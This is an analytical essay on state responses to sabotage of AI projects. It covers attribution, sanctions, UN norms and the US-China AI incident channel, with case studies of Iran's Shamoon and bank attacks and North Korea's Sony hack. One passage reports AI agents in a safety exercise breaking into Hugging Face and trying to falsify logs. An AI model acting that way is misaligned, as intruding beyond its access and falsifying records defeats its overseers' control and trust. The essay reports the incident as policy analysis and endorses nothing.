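If B retaliated every time it found traces, more than half of its reprisals would follow accidents. An innocent A would see an unprovoked attack and might respond, so a spiral could begin without any initial sabotage. B's threat would also deter less, because A has less reason to hold back if it may suffer a reprisal anyway. If B waited until it was nearly certain, A could sabotage it quietly without much fear. Better evidence would ease this dilemma, but Wildeford and Delaney expect attribution to get harder as AI improves, since AI systems could imitate another country's coding style and habits. A third state could use such systems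 to set two rivals against each other.

Developers watch training closely and, according to MIRI's critique, would plausibly notice interference long before the end of a run. This offers some reassurance, but they could notice that a run had gone wrong without knowing why. Being able to return to a saved version may matter more, because if a laboratory loses only a few days of work, its government has little reason to retaliate on doubtful evidence.

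Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution holds up for preventive sabotage, because a project slows down whether or not its owners know why. But it doesn't help a government decide whom to punish. The commenter's reply that physical strikes are attributable is more useful, since a missile leaves little doubt that an attack took place, and often little about who launched it. A state is therefore likely to have its best evidence after a physical attack, when responding in kind is most dangerous. After quiet sabotage, when a quiet response would be more likely to stay limited, it may not know whether it was attacked.

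## The case for answering by other means

A government that isn't sure who sabotaged its AI project can still respond with measures it can later withdraw. It can name the state it suspects and apply lawful pressure, such as sanctions, while it repairs the damage. Supporters of this approach want the victim to leave the attacker's AI projects alone, mainly to protect the victim's own projects.

### The argument from exposure

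A state that retaliates in kind helps make AI facilities an accepted target, which harms the side whose facilities are easier to reach. For example, states A and B might each start with 100 units of computing power. If attacks on data centers become routine and B's sites are easier to hit, B might lose a tenth of its computing power each year and A only a twentieth. After three years, ignoring new construction, B would have about 73 units and A about 86, even if B had answered every attack.

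The large American chip owners are exposed because of how they build their data centers and who uses them. Owning more chips doesn't in itself make a state more exposed, and these owners have more to spare than their Chinese rivals. According to *Clouds of war* (2026), an analysis from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, operators prepare for hackers and natural disasters but not for military attacks. Data centers are often the size of small cities, which makes them hard to hide and extremely expensive to defend, and many also run civilian services.

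Accepting AI facilities as targets would also benefit states that have few of their own, because they could attack an American data center without worrying much about retaliation in kind. The Iran war offers some support for this argument. US and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centers in Tehran in March 2026, after Iranian drones struck American-owned ones in the Gulf. *In the Line of Fire*, by the lawyers Hickey, Glick and colleagues (2026), reports that Iranian news agencies then listed dozens more sites in the region as suitable targets. But Iran might have published the list even if the data centers in Tehran had not been bombed.

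A government that openly retaliates against AI facilities will find it harder to object when a third state attacks them too. Sabotage that is covert and denied doesn't establish that such attacks are acceptable. The victim's restraint can therefore still matter for other states, though it may come too late for the original attacker, which has already treated AI facilities as targets.

### What allies will join

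Sanctions do more damage when several governments impose them, since the target has fewer other countries to trade with. Allies also have reason to prefer sanctions to sabotage, because they can impose sanctions openly under their own laws, without sharing secret plans or becoming parties to an attack.

Some allies also host data centers that could be attacked. UNIDIR notes that cloud companies spread their work across borders, and that a state at war might feel compelled to strike sites in neutral countries. If an ally with American data centers on its soil took part in sabotage, those data centers would become more likely targets.

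Allies won't automatically join sanctions, though. They would lose trade, and they may ask for evidence that the victim would rather keep secret, such as how its spies got into the attacker's networks.

### Time to find the culprit

A slower response gives investigators time. In the earlier invented example, where one in ten serious training failures was sabotage, suspicious traces raised the probability of sabotage to about 47 percent. Several more weeks of work might turn up a second, independent piece of evidence, which investigators would find in 70 percent of sabotaged runs but only 5 percent of accidental failures. The odds of sabotage would then be

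(0.08 / 0.09) × (0.70 / 0.05) ≈ 12.4,

or a probability of about 93 percent. The government would still have to show which state was responsible, but it would be far less likely to punish someone for an accident.

Early intelligence can be badly wrong. The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged ‘nuclear’ cargo* relays a CNN report, based on unnamed sources, that a chatbot mistook a Chinese ship's cargo for nuclear components bound for Iran. US forces were preparing to seize the ship, with warplanes already in the air, when officials looked at the intelligence more carefully.

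A government can lift sanctions if later evidence clears the suspect, but it can't undo a strike. Waiting for evidence hurts a state that mainly wants to restore the balance in the AI race, though. That state may do better to put its effort into recovery, which doesn't require knowing who attacked.

### Limits on targets

Supporters of restraint also want rules that put some targets off limits. In 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed on norms for state behavior in cyberspace. Under one of them, states should not conduct or knowingly allow cyber operations that damage critical infrastructure serving the public. The norms are nonbinding, as Hickey and colleagues point out, and this one doesn't cover missiles or drones. It applies more clearly to a cloud data center that hospitals and banks depend on than to a cluster that only trains models, because the cluster may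 not yet serve the public.

States have continued these talks since 2018 in two UN working groups, with companies and other outsiders taking part, but the norms remain voluntary. UNIDIR sees the next forum, the Global Mechanism, as a chance to discuss protecting data and infrastructure that civilian and military users share.

The International Committee of the Red Cross is developing a digital emblem, a cryptographically secured, machine-readable marker. It would identify the computer systems of hospitals, certain humanitarian organizations and others that the laws of war already protect, so that an attacker could recognize and avoid them. According to Hickey and colleagues, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, chartered a working group on the emblem in July 2025, and a prototype deployment followed a year later. The laws behind the emblem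 are binding, but the emblem itself adds no legal protection. A commercial AI laboratory would not normally qualify for it, and it may not help data centers with both civilian and military users.

UNIDIR wants governments and technology companies to assess the risk of attacks on data centers and agree on who is responsible for reducing it. It also asks whether the duty to protect civilians in war requires states to keep military and civilian data centers physically separate. UNIDIR and the UN human rights office have started work on voluntary guidelines for companies whose AI has military uses.

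The digital rights group SMEX goes further, arguing that data centers should not be lawful targets and that governments and operators should strictly separate military from civilian uses. Hickey and colleagues write that this separation may not be feasible for many companies at present, partly because governments buy the same commercial services as everyone else.

None of these measures specifically forbids sabotaging a frontier AI project. The 2015 norm comes closest, but it covers only cyberattacks on projects that count as critical infrastructure. A binding global rule looks unlikely for now. President Trump opposed global regulation of AI at a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A government that fears a rival's project may also be unwilling to promise not to sabotage it.

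### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China have made more progress on a way to talk during an AI emergency. Their first attempt, at talks in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. Chinese officials dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* also recounts that the United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, however, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

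The US and Chinese governments became more interested in 2026, when the AI company Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York on September 20. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides did not discuss chip export controls.

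Later that week, Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and a dialogue on risks and benefits. The quoted phrase comes from a White House fact sheet (Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026), where SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

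Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that the U.S.-China AI incident channel would carry rapid warnings about serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff it, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

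Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, and Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed not to let AI take major military action without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Such an agreement would not prevent a person from ordering sabotage.

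### The hours after suspected sabotage

The Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow was meant to help avoid "dangerous delays, misunderstandings, and misreadings" in a crisis (Miller 2020, *Nuclear Hotlines*). A channel for AI could serve a similar purpose if investigators in state B trace an intrusion in a failed cluster to state A.

The intruder might be an AI agent that nobody in A's government sent. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to falsify logs. If they had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead, Beijing might well have suspected the US government.

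If A already knew about such an agent, it could warn B before B found the intrusion. Otherwise B could describe what it had found, say that it had not yet decided who was responsible, and ask for help by a deadline. A could then shut the agent down and send technical details to help B clear its systems. B could check whether the details matched its own evidence and whether the activity stopped when A said it would. If B still decided to impose sanctions, it could tell A through the channel that no military action would follow.

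How much time leaders have depends on the target. Experts warn in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* that AI interference with a nuclear command network could leave leaders only minutes to judge whether the other side had attacked. Losing a training run is less urgent, because the victim can still defend itself and can usually wait for an answer.

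A simple denial should hardly change B's estimate of whether A is guilty, since an innocent government would deny the attack and a guilty one probably would too. Help that B can check is better evidence, but it isn't conclusive. A guilty A could blame a rogue agent and then make a show of stopping it, though that excuse would be less believable the second time.

B may also hesitate to describe the damage to a state that may have caused it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that how long the channel lasts would depend on how it protects sensitive information. He said both governments would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents at home, and then agree on when to notify each other. The reporting requirement matters especially in the United States, where a private company will probably be the first to notice that its cluster has failed.

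The two governments have presented the channel as a way to warn about AI incidents, and they haven't said whether it covers accusations of sabotage. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, also quoted by VOA, says it might handle deliberate attacks that use AI. An attack by missile or by a bribed employee might fall outside it, though the planned military channel could perhaps handle a missile strike.

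### Whether the attacker pays enough

Lawful measures may do the attacker too little harm. A government that has gained seven months in the AI race could decide the gain was worth a few indictments and frozen bank accounts, and being publicly blamed won't trouble it much if it expected that anyway.

Trade restrictions can do more harm to an AI program. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. This was part of the US technology competition with China, but a similar measure could answer sabotage by slowing the attacker's project without destroying anything.

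However, a government has less left to threaten when restrictions are already in force. The Straits Times reports that Bessent also said China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it may buy with a license, while it tried to build its own. China can also retaliate with restrictions of its own. Wu notes that it restricted rare earth exports in 2025 in response to US tariffs. Economic retaliation can therefore escalate too, although governments can reverse it more easily than they can rebuild a data center.

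Critics can also point out that norms have not stopped attacks. More than a decade after the UN norm on critical infrastructure, US agencies were still warning that Iranian state-sponsored hackers were targeting such infrastructure, according to Hickey and colleagues. Supporters can reply that a norm makes it easier for other governments to join sanctions, because it gives them a shared standard for condemning an attack. They may add that the norm has prevented some attacks, but nobody can count attacks that never happened, so this is weak evidence for either side.

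A better answer to both objections is to reduce what the attacker gains. If saved copies and spare chips cut the victim's delay from seven months to two weeks, a much smaller penalty could be enough to deter the sabotage. But the victim has to prepare before the attack, and sanctions afterwards won't recover the lost time.

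## Iran's attacks on Saudi Aramco and American banks after Stuxnet

Iran is the usual example of a state that responded to sabotage by attacking companies. Foreign saboteurs damaged its uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and later erased data across its oil industry. In 2012, hackers whom US officials linked to Iran wiped computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco and repeatedly knocked the websites of American banks offline. If these attacks were retaliation for the sabotage, a government that sabotages a rival's AI project should expect attacks on companies at home, including ones unrelated to AI.

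The order of events rules out some explanations, since nobody can retaliate for something that hasn't happened yet.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Researchers discover Stuxnet, which has damaged centrifuges at Natanz |
| December 2011 | Occasional attacks on US financial companies begin, according to US prosecutors |
| April 2012 | Malware erases data at Iran's oil ministry and national oil company |
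| June 2012 | The New York Times reports that the United States and Israel made Stuxnet |
| August 15, 2012 | Malware called Shamoon erases data at Saudi Aramco |
| Late August 2012 | A similar attack hits RasGas, a gas company in Qatar |
| September 2012 to May 2013 | Attacks on US financial companies become almost weekly |

### Sabotage at Natanz and in the oil industry

Anderson and Sadjadpour (2018) write in *Iran's Cyber Threat*, a Carnegie Endowment study, that Stuxnet destroyed more than 1,000 centrifuges and set Iran's nuclear program back by more than a year. The German Marshall Fund's *Cheap Havoc* puts the loss at a fifth of Iran's centrifuges, while MIRI cites a loss of 11 percent of those within the malware's reach.

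*NSA Claims Iran Learned from Western Cyberattacks* (The Intercept, 2015) recounts a June 2012 New York Times story that relied on people who had taken part in the Stuxnet operation. According to that account, President Obama secretly ordered the attacks and worried that if the United States admitted to using cyberweapons, other countries and hackers would cite this to justify their own.

The April 2012 attack used a wiper, malicious software that destroys the data on the machines it infects. It disabled computers at Iran's Ministry of Petroleum and the National Iranian Oil Company. Federal Times' *Iran's cyber strategy* says it also reached Kharg Island, the country's most important oil export terminal. Anderson and Sadjadpour note reports that Israel carried out this attack alone. The wiper hit ordinary office computers in the industry that funded much of the Iranian state, whereas Stuxnet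 had hit specialized machines in the nuclear program.

Iran had other grievances in 2012. Its intelligence minister said in June that nuclear facilities had suffered another "massive cyber attack". Iranian officials also found new evidence that the United States was preparing to spy on or attack their networks, according to TimesLIVE's *Document reveals escalating cyberwar between Iran, US* (2015). By August, Iran had several possible reasons to strike, and Stuxnet may not have been the most important.

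### What Shamoon destroyed and what kept running

Shamoon began erasing data at Aramco on the morning of August 15, 2012, when most employees were at home for a religious holiday. It left an image of a burning American flag on the machines. US Defense Secretary Leon Panetta said it had made more than 30,000 computers useless, according to MPR News' *Iran hackers behind Gulf oil cyberattacks, U.S. says* (2012). Chris Kubecka, a security adviser who joined the recovery effort, later put the number at more than 35,000, which *How to Implement IT Security after a Cyber Meltdown* describes as over half of the company's Windows systems. Perlroth (2012) reported in *Details of cyber attack against Saudi energy giant* that the malware wiped three-quarters of Aramco's personal computers.

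Oil production continued because Aramco kept the computers that control its wells and plants on a separate network. A company vice president called the attack a failure for that reason. Beckerman (2022), in *Is there a cyber security dilemma?*, points out that the attackers may not have meant to stop production. They may have known enough about Aramco to cause heavy costs while staying well short of starting a war.

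Aramco said within two weeks of the attack that it had restored its main internal network, according to AFP's *US thinks Iran behind cyberattack in Saudi* (2012). Beckerman cites an estimate that operations took about five months to return to normal. Both can be true, since a company can reconnect its network long before its staff can work normally. Employees went without email for months and communicated by fax. Aramco sent its private planes to Southeast Asia to collect hard drives straight from the factories, and bought so many that world prices rose. Payment systems failed too. Weeks after the attack, tankers were still queuing to be filled, and Saudi Arabia had a temporary fuel shortage although its wells were working.

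Estimates of the damage to equipment range from $10 million to $100 million. Beckerman also reports that the recovery and a new security operation cost Aramco closer to half a billion dollars. Much of that money bought protection the company had lacked, so counting all of it as damage would exaggerate what the attackers achieved.

RasGas, the second victim, was a joint venture between the American company ExxonMobil and the state-controlled Qatar Petroleum. Shamoon therefore hit one company partly owned by a private American firm, although accounts of the episode usually focus on Aramco.

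### The campaign against American banks

The attacks on American banks were denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or network with traffic until legitimate users can't reach it, and they did not destroy data. A group calling itself the Izz ad-Din al-Qassam Cyber Fighters announced the campaign in September 2012 and named it Operation Ababil.

US prosecutors charged seven Iranians over the campaign in 2016. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Sealed Indictment* alleges that the attacks hit about 46 financial companies on at least 176 days. After September 2012, they usually came between Tuesday and Thursday, during American business hours. The traffic reached about 140 gigabits per second, up to three times what some victims' servers could handle. On certain days, hundreds of thousands of customers couldn't reach their accounts online. The companies spent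 tens of millions of dollars dealing with the attacks. They lost no customer account data, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Charges Against Seven Iranians*, which also states that the charges are only accusations.

Anderson and Sadjadpour put the damage at hundreds of millions of dollars in one passage and at tens of millions in another, where they cite the FBI. The lower figure is safer to use because it matches the indictment. That is a small loss for 46 companies that included Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase and the New York Stock Exchange. Anderson and Sadjadpour report that individual American banks were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on cybersecurity.

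The banks also got better at defending themselves, and later phases of the campaign did less harm. A fourth phase in July 2013, after the period the indictment covers, had little visible effect.

### How firmly the evidence points to Iran

American officials publicly blamed Iran for Shamoon without offering specific evidence, as the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Shamoon (2012)* notes. Two months after the attack, *U.S. suspects Iran behind wave of cyberattacks* (Shanker and Sanger, 2012) reported that intelligence officials were increasingly convinced that Iran had a role in both the Saudi and the bank attacks. Saudi Arabia never named a culprit, and its Interior Ministry said only that the attack had come from several countries, which it declined to identify.

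Better evidence appeared in 2015, when The Intercept published a secret US National Security Agency (NSA) document that Edward Snowden had leaked. NSA staff wrote it in April 2013 before a meeting with their British counterparts, and the Council on Foreign Relations describes it as talking points for the agency's director. They attributed the Aramco attack to Iran without qualification. The NSA never meant to publish the document, so it had no reason to exaggerate its confidence for the public, though the agency could still have been wrong.

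Prosecutors allege that the seven men they named in the bank attacks worked for two private Iranian security companies, ITSecTeam and Mersad, which did work for the government, including the Revolutionary Guard Corps. One of the men allegedly received credit toward his compulsory military service for his hacking. A weaker early argument for Iranian involvement was officials' belief that only a state could produce so much traffic. According to Tom's Guide, later attacks by others showed that this belief was wrong.

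### Why Iran attacked the banks

The NSA document is also the best evidence of motive. Meister's *Wie man in den Wald ruft* reproduces a passage in which the agency wrote that intercepted communications indicated that the bank attacks were "in retaliation to Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector". It added that senior Iranian officials knew about them. The document carries some weight because the NSA was writing in secret for its own side, and an agency looking for a flattering explanation would probably not have said that Western actions had brought on the attacks.

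But "Western activities" could mean Stuxnet, the killing of Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012, or the whole effort to stop Iran's nuclear program. The published passage doesn't include the intercepts, so outsiders can't check how the NSA interpreted them. Officials who knew about the attacks didn't necessarily order them. The NSA's explanation also may not cover the earliest attacks, because the agency dated the series from August 2012, while prosecutors say that occasional attacks began in December 2011.

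The attackers gave a different reason, presenting themselves as Muslims angry about an online film insulting the Prophet Muhammad and demanding its removal from YouTube. US intelligence officials quickly rejected this explanation, according to Tom's Guide. The film caused an international outcry in September 2012, which could explain why the attacks became more frequent that month, but not why they had started nine months earlier. The film could also have been a convenient cover for a campaign already under way.

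A more serious rival explanation is that Iran was retaliating for financial sanctions. American and European measures were cutting Iranian banks off from the international financial system, so an attack on American banks would be retaliation in kind, though for economic pressure rather than sabotage. Sanctions were tightening when the attacks began and when they became more frequent. However, this explanation rests on the choice of target and the timing, while the NSA claimed to have intercepted communications that pointed to the nuclear dispute.

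Iran's leaders may not have separated the sanctions from the sabotage. Both aimed to stop the nuclear program, and a commander who resented one presumably resented the other. Either motive could also explain why the campaign ended. Iran elected Hassan Rouhani in June 2013 on a promise to improve the economy by resolving the nuclear standoff, and Anderson and Sadjadpour note that disruptive attacks between Iran and the United States subsided after the nuclear deal of 2015. The deal offered Iran both relief from sanctions and a less hostile relationship.

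If sanctions alone led Iran to attack private American banks almost weekly for nine months, a state that responds to sabotage lawfully, by imposing sanctions, can't assume its companies will be safe. A government that imposed sanctions on the saboteur of its AI project would still need to warn its banks and cloud companies to expect an attack.

### Why Iran attacked Aramco

The NSA called the bank attacks retaliation in its document, but it didn't use that word for the Shamoon attack on Aramco. It wrote that Iran, whose own oil industry had suffered a similar attack in April 2012, had shown that it could learn from what others did. Iran could have copied the method from its enemies and used it for a purpose other than retaliation.

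Anderson and Sadjadpour interpret Shamoon as retaliation. They think that the April wiper probably inspired it, since both attacks destroyed stored data, and that Iran was potentially avenging attacks on its oil industry. The four-month gap between the two attacks is consistent with this. Federal Times relays a claim that the code in both was almost identical, but this is doubtful because investigators who examined the damaged Iranian hard drives never recovered a copy of the wiper to compare.

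The security analyst Jeffrey Carr rejected the retaliation theory in *Ridiculous Administration Premise on U.S., Iran, and Saudi Aramco* (2012), arguing that no country avenges American cyberattacks by attacking a different nation. He thought Iran was warning Saudi Arabia not to pump more oil while sanctions held back Iranian exports. His explanation gives Iran a direct reason to choose Aramco, which the retaliation theory lacks. But he was too quick to rule out an attack on a third country, since a state that can't do much harm to its main enemy may attack that enemy's allies instead. The burning American flag also suggests that the attackers wanted Washington's attention.

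The group that claimed the attack, the Cutting Sword of Justice, accused the Saudi royal family of using oil money to support oppression in countries such as Syria and Bahrain, and called Aramco the family's largest source of funds. It did not mention Stuxnet or sanctions. Most analysts regard the group as a front, but its complaint matched a real dispute between Iran and Saudi Arabia. Saudi troops had entered Bahrain in 2011 to help the government against a largely Shia protest movement, and the two countries backed opposite sides in Syria.

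Beckerman argues against looking for a single provocation. She says cyberattacks had become a normal part of a rivalry in which the two governments opposed each other on almost every issue, and Shamoon was one of many episodes. Later events give her some support. A new version of Shamoon hit Saudi government agencies and companies from November 2016 to January 2017, after the nuclear deal, when American and Iranian attacks on each other had died down. It displayed a photograph of Alan Kurdi, a drowned Syrian child, and contained references to Yemen. Iran's quarrels with Saudi Arabia were apparently enough to provoke a wiper attack without any recent sabotage by the West.

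Retaliation for the April wiper remains a plausible motive for the 2012 attack on Saudi Aramco, possibly alongside the other motives. The evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that Iran attacked the banks in response to Western pressure on its nuclear program.

### What Shamoon did and did not match

The Saudi state owned all of Aramco in 2012 and sold no shares to the public until 2019, so the attack on Aramco was an attack on government property and on the government's main source of income. People often mistake it for an attack on a private company, which makes it seem more like an attack on an American AI company than it was. The American banks are the better example of private companies suffering because of a dispute between governments.

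The United States and Israel, not Saudi Arabia, reportedly sabotaged Natanz with Stuxnet. If Shamoon was retaliation, Iran directed it at a partner of the United States. Saudi Arabia's connection to the April wiper was even weaker, because Israel was the only reported attacker and the two countries had no formal relations.

In the April attack, someone had erased data at Iran's national oil company, and with Shamoon, Iran apparently did the same to Saudi Arabia's. In that sense Shamoon was retaliation in kind, but against a different country. It bore little resemblance to Stuxnet, which had broken machines in a secret military-related program. The bank attacks resembled neither Stuxnet nor the April attack.

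A government that sabotages an AI project may therefore put more than its own AI companies at risk. The victim may hit an ally's facilities, as Iran apparently did, or a different industry. An American operation against a Chinese laboratory might lead to an attack on a data center in the Gulf whose owners and host government had no part in the decision.

### Reachable, valuable and poorly defended

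The limits on what Iran's hackers could reach explain its choice of targets better than a policy of retaliating in kind. Anderson and Sadjadpour describe Iran as a third-tier cyber power. They judge that it could not have carried out anything like the Natanz operation, and that most American government networks were too well protected for its hackers. Aramco and the banks were easier to reach, and an interruption at either would cost money and attract publicity.

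Aramco had reportedly spent most of its security budget on the network that controls production, which left its office network exposed. Its most valuable equipment survived, but the company spent months recovering. An AI company could make the same mistake if it guarded its model weights and training clusters but neglected everything else. Training could continue while staff lost their email and the billing system failed. Flooding the company's public service with traffic, as in the bank attacks, would cut off paying customers without touching the models.

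Iran also had to consider how its targets might retaliate. Anderson and Sadjadpour suggest that it held back from destroying data at the Israeli institutions it had broken into partly because Israel could retaliate severely, whereas Saudi Arabia posed no such threat. Saudi Arabia responded quietly to Shamoon. Its foreign ministry never became directly involved, according to Beckerman, and the kingdom built up its cyber defenses over the following years. Poor defenses and a low risk of retaliation may have made Aramco a more attractive target than any Israeli company, even though Israel was a suspect in both the Natanz and the April attacks.

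Attackers can also choose targets of little value because they have the opportunity to attack them. Prosecutors allege that one of the seven defendants repeatedly gained access to the controls of a small dam in Rye, New York, in 2013. He might have been able to open its sluice gate if workers hadn't disconnected it for maintenance. Iran probably didn't choose this dam for its importance.

### How far the case can be stretched

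Iran attacked Aramco and the banks within months of each other, during the same confrontation, and perhaps under the same decision-makers. Whatever made it willing to attack companies in August 2012 probably made it willing in September as well, so the two episodes don't count as independent tests.

Iran's response also comes from a biased sample, because people study it for how conspicuous it was. Anderson and Sadjadpour contrast it with the secrecy of the operations against Iran, and say that the retaliatory attacks were meant to attract as much attention as possible. A state that suffered sabotage and did nothing would attract much less study, and a state that retaliated secretly might never enter the record. The case shows that attacks on companies can follow sabotage, but it can't show how often this happens.

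No one knows what Iran would have done if nobody had sabotaged it. Stuxnet may have made Iran invest more in hacking, and the NSA worried that Iran had learned new methods from Western attacks. But Iran was also willing to attack companies over other grievances. In 2009, before Stuxnet was discovered, pro-government hackers took Twitter offline for several hours during protests over a disputed election. In 2014 Iranians attacked the casino company Las Vegas Sands after its owner, Sheldon Adelson, called for military force against Iran.

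The case offers little evidence that retaliation deters further sabotage. Iran reported additional disruptive attacks later in 2012, on its central bank, its culture ministry and its offshore drilling platforms. It may have exaggerated, since it liked to present itself as the victim. If the reports were accurate, hitting Aramco and the banks had not made Iran's enemies stop. Iran's retaliation also did not replace its lost centrifuges or slow a rival's program, which are the kinds of results a state would want if it were trying to restore the balance in an AI race.

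Iran was also far weaker than the countries it blamed, and it had no realistic way to sabotage an American or Israeli nuclear facility in return. China and the United States might be able to reach each other's AI clusters, and if so, they would have less reason to attack a bank instead of the project they feared. Either might still choose a bank if the clusters were well guarded, or if it thought that blocking customers' logins for a few days would make its point with less risk of war.

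## North Korea's attack on Sony Pictures in 2014

In November 2014, hackers erased data on about half of the computers at Sony Pictures Entertainment, a Hollywood studio owned by the Japanese company Sony. The US government blamed North Korea, which had protested for months against a Sony comedy about a plot to kill its leader. North Korea's grievance was a film, whereas Iran had suffered sabotage before the attacks of 2012. The case is most useful for its aftermath, when the US government had to decide in public how to respond to a destructive attack on a private company.

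### The film and the protests

In *The Interview*, the CIA recruits a talk-show host and his producer to assassinate Kim Jong-un. Soon after the first trailer appeared in June 2014, a North Korean spokesman said releasing the film would be "the most blatant act of terrorism and war" and threatened a "merciless counter-measure", according to Elkind's *Sony Pictures* (2015), a three-part investigation in Fortune magazine. North Korea also complained to the White House and the United Nations. In October it sent the US National Security Council a letter saying the film's "wire-pullers" would get "due retaliation". The letter appears in the US Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2018).

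Sony tried to make the film less offensive by removing its own name from the credits, spending $550,000 to alter images of the Kim family, toning down Kim's death scene and postponing the release to Christmas. Elkind found much less evidence that the studio tried to protect its computers. Bruce Bennett, a North Korea specialist at RAND, says he told the studio's chief executive, Michael Lynton, that a cyberattack was possible, but Sony denies this. In March 2013, an attack widely blamed on North Korea had already erased 30,000 computers at South Korean banks and broadcasters and caused $700 million in damage.

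### The wiped computers and the canceled release

The hackers got into Sony's network in September 2014 and spent about two months preparing. On November 21 they emailed senior employees to demand money, without mentioning the film. Three days later, employees who logged in heard gunfire from their computers and saw threats from a group calling itself the Guardians of Peace. Within an hour, malware had erased 3,262 of the studio's 6,797 personal computers and 837 of its 1,555 servers, by Elkind's count. The Register's *Stale pizza, backup BlackBerrys, payroll panic* (2014) gives a higher figure for the servers, 75 percent, but Elkind's exact counts are probably more reliable. The studio went back to fax machines and paid its 7,000 employees with paper checks.

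The hackers had copied much of the data before destroying it. Over the next three weeks they published nine batches of it, including private emails, salary lists and more than 47,000 Social Security numbers. They also leaked five films, four of them unreleased. They never leaked *The Interview*, although a copy was on one of the servers they had broken into.

On December 8, two weeks after the computers failed, the group publicly demanded that Sony stop showing "the movie of terrorism". On December 16 it threatened cinemas that planned to screen the film and told people to remember September 11, 2001. Major chains dropped the film, and Sony canceled the Christmas release. After a public outcry, the studio reversed its decision and released the film on December 24, online and in a few hundred cinemas.

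The threat briefly succeeded because it frightened cinema chains, which hadn't made the film and whose computers still worked. The chains had to consider their customers' safety, and they could show another comedy instead. The US government could condemn the threat but couldn't order them to show the film. If an attacker threatened the data center owner or power utility that an AI laboratory relies on, that company might likewise withdraw even if the laboratory and the government wanted to continue.

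### What the attack cost

Sony first reported that the attack cost it $15 million in the quarter ending in December 2014, according to TechCentral.ie's *Sony hack cost $15m, earnings unaffected*. Sony's *Form 20-F* (2015), its annual report to US regulators, puts the cost for the year to March 2015 at about $41 million, or about a twelfth of the film business's operating income. Most of this was for investigating the attack and repairing the damage. The attack also kept Sony from closing its third-quarter accounts on time.

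These figures leave out some of the harm. In 2015 Sony agreed to pay up to $8 million to employees whose personal information had leaked. Kushner mentions outside estimates of $150 million to $300 million for the total cost in *The Hacking of Hollywood*. Sony's own figure is better documented, but it doesn't include the cost of damaged relationships or employees' lost time.

Even so, Sony had suffered a more expensive attack in 2011, when hackers who were never identified stole data from its PlayStation gaming network and forced it offline for 24 days. That attack cost $171 million, about four times the amount in Sony's annual report for the 2014 attack. The attack on Sony Pictures became an international crisis because of who was behind it and what they demanded, rather than because of its cost.

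Sony's security was weak partly because the studio treated security as an ordinary business cost. Elkind quotes its security chief, Jason Spaltro, saying in 2007, "I will not invest $10 million to avoid a possible $1 million loss." This reasoning can be sensible for a company that counts only its own losses, but it works less well when a dispute between governments might lead to an attack on the company, because its government may then have to deal with a crisis that better security could have prevented.

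### How the FBI identified North Korea

The FBI publicly blamed the North Korean government on December 19, 25 days after the computers failed. The US Department of Justice's *Update in Sony Investigation* gives three reasons. The malware shared code and methods with programs that the FBI knew North Koreans had written. It contained internet addresses that had been in contact with known North Korean ones. The tools also resembled those used in the 2013 attack on South Korea. The FBI said it had more evidence that it could not publish without exposing its sources and methods.

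Several outside experts doubted that North Korea was responsible. Sam Glines, who ran the security company Norse, told CNN that North Korea was "unequivocally" not behind the attack (quoted on the blog Rogers Park Bench, 2014). Norse suspected former Sony employees and thought North Korea had only praised the attack afterwards. According to Elkind, Norse had tried to sell its services to Sony three weeks before the attack. The company stood to gain from the publicity, though that doesn't show its theory was wrong.

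The skeptics had some reasonable arguments. Hackers can copy each other's code and route their traffic through other people's computers, and this group's first email asked for money without mentioning the film. According to the online article *Sony Pictures Entertainment hack*, the security expert Lucas Zaichkowsky also said that state hackers don't give themselves names like "Guardians of Peace". That argument was weaker, because Iran's suspected hackers had used similar names two years earlier when they claimed the attacks on Aramco and the American banks.

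US officials had better evidence than they had published. In January 2015, FBI Director James Comey said that the hackers had sometimes failed to hide their location and had connected from internet addresses that only North Koreans used. Other officials told the New York Times that the NSA had broken into North Korean networks years before. A magazine's introduction to an extract from *Dark Territory* (2016), the journalist Fred Kaplan's history of cyberwar, says the US government's elite hacking unit was absolutely certain that North Korea was responsible.

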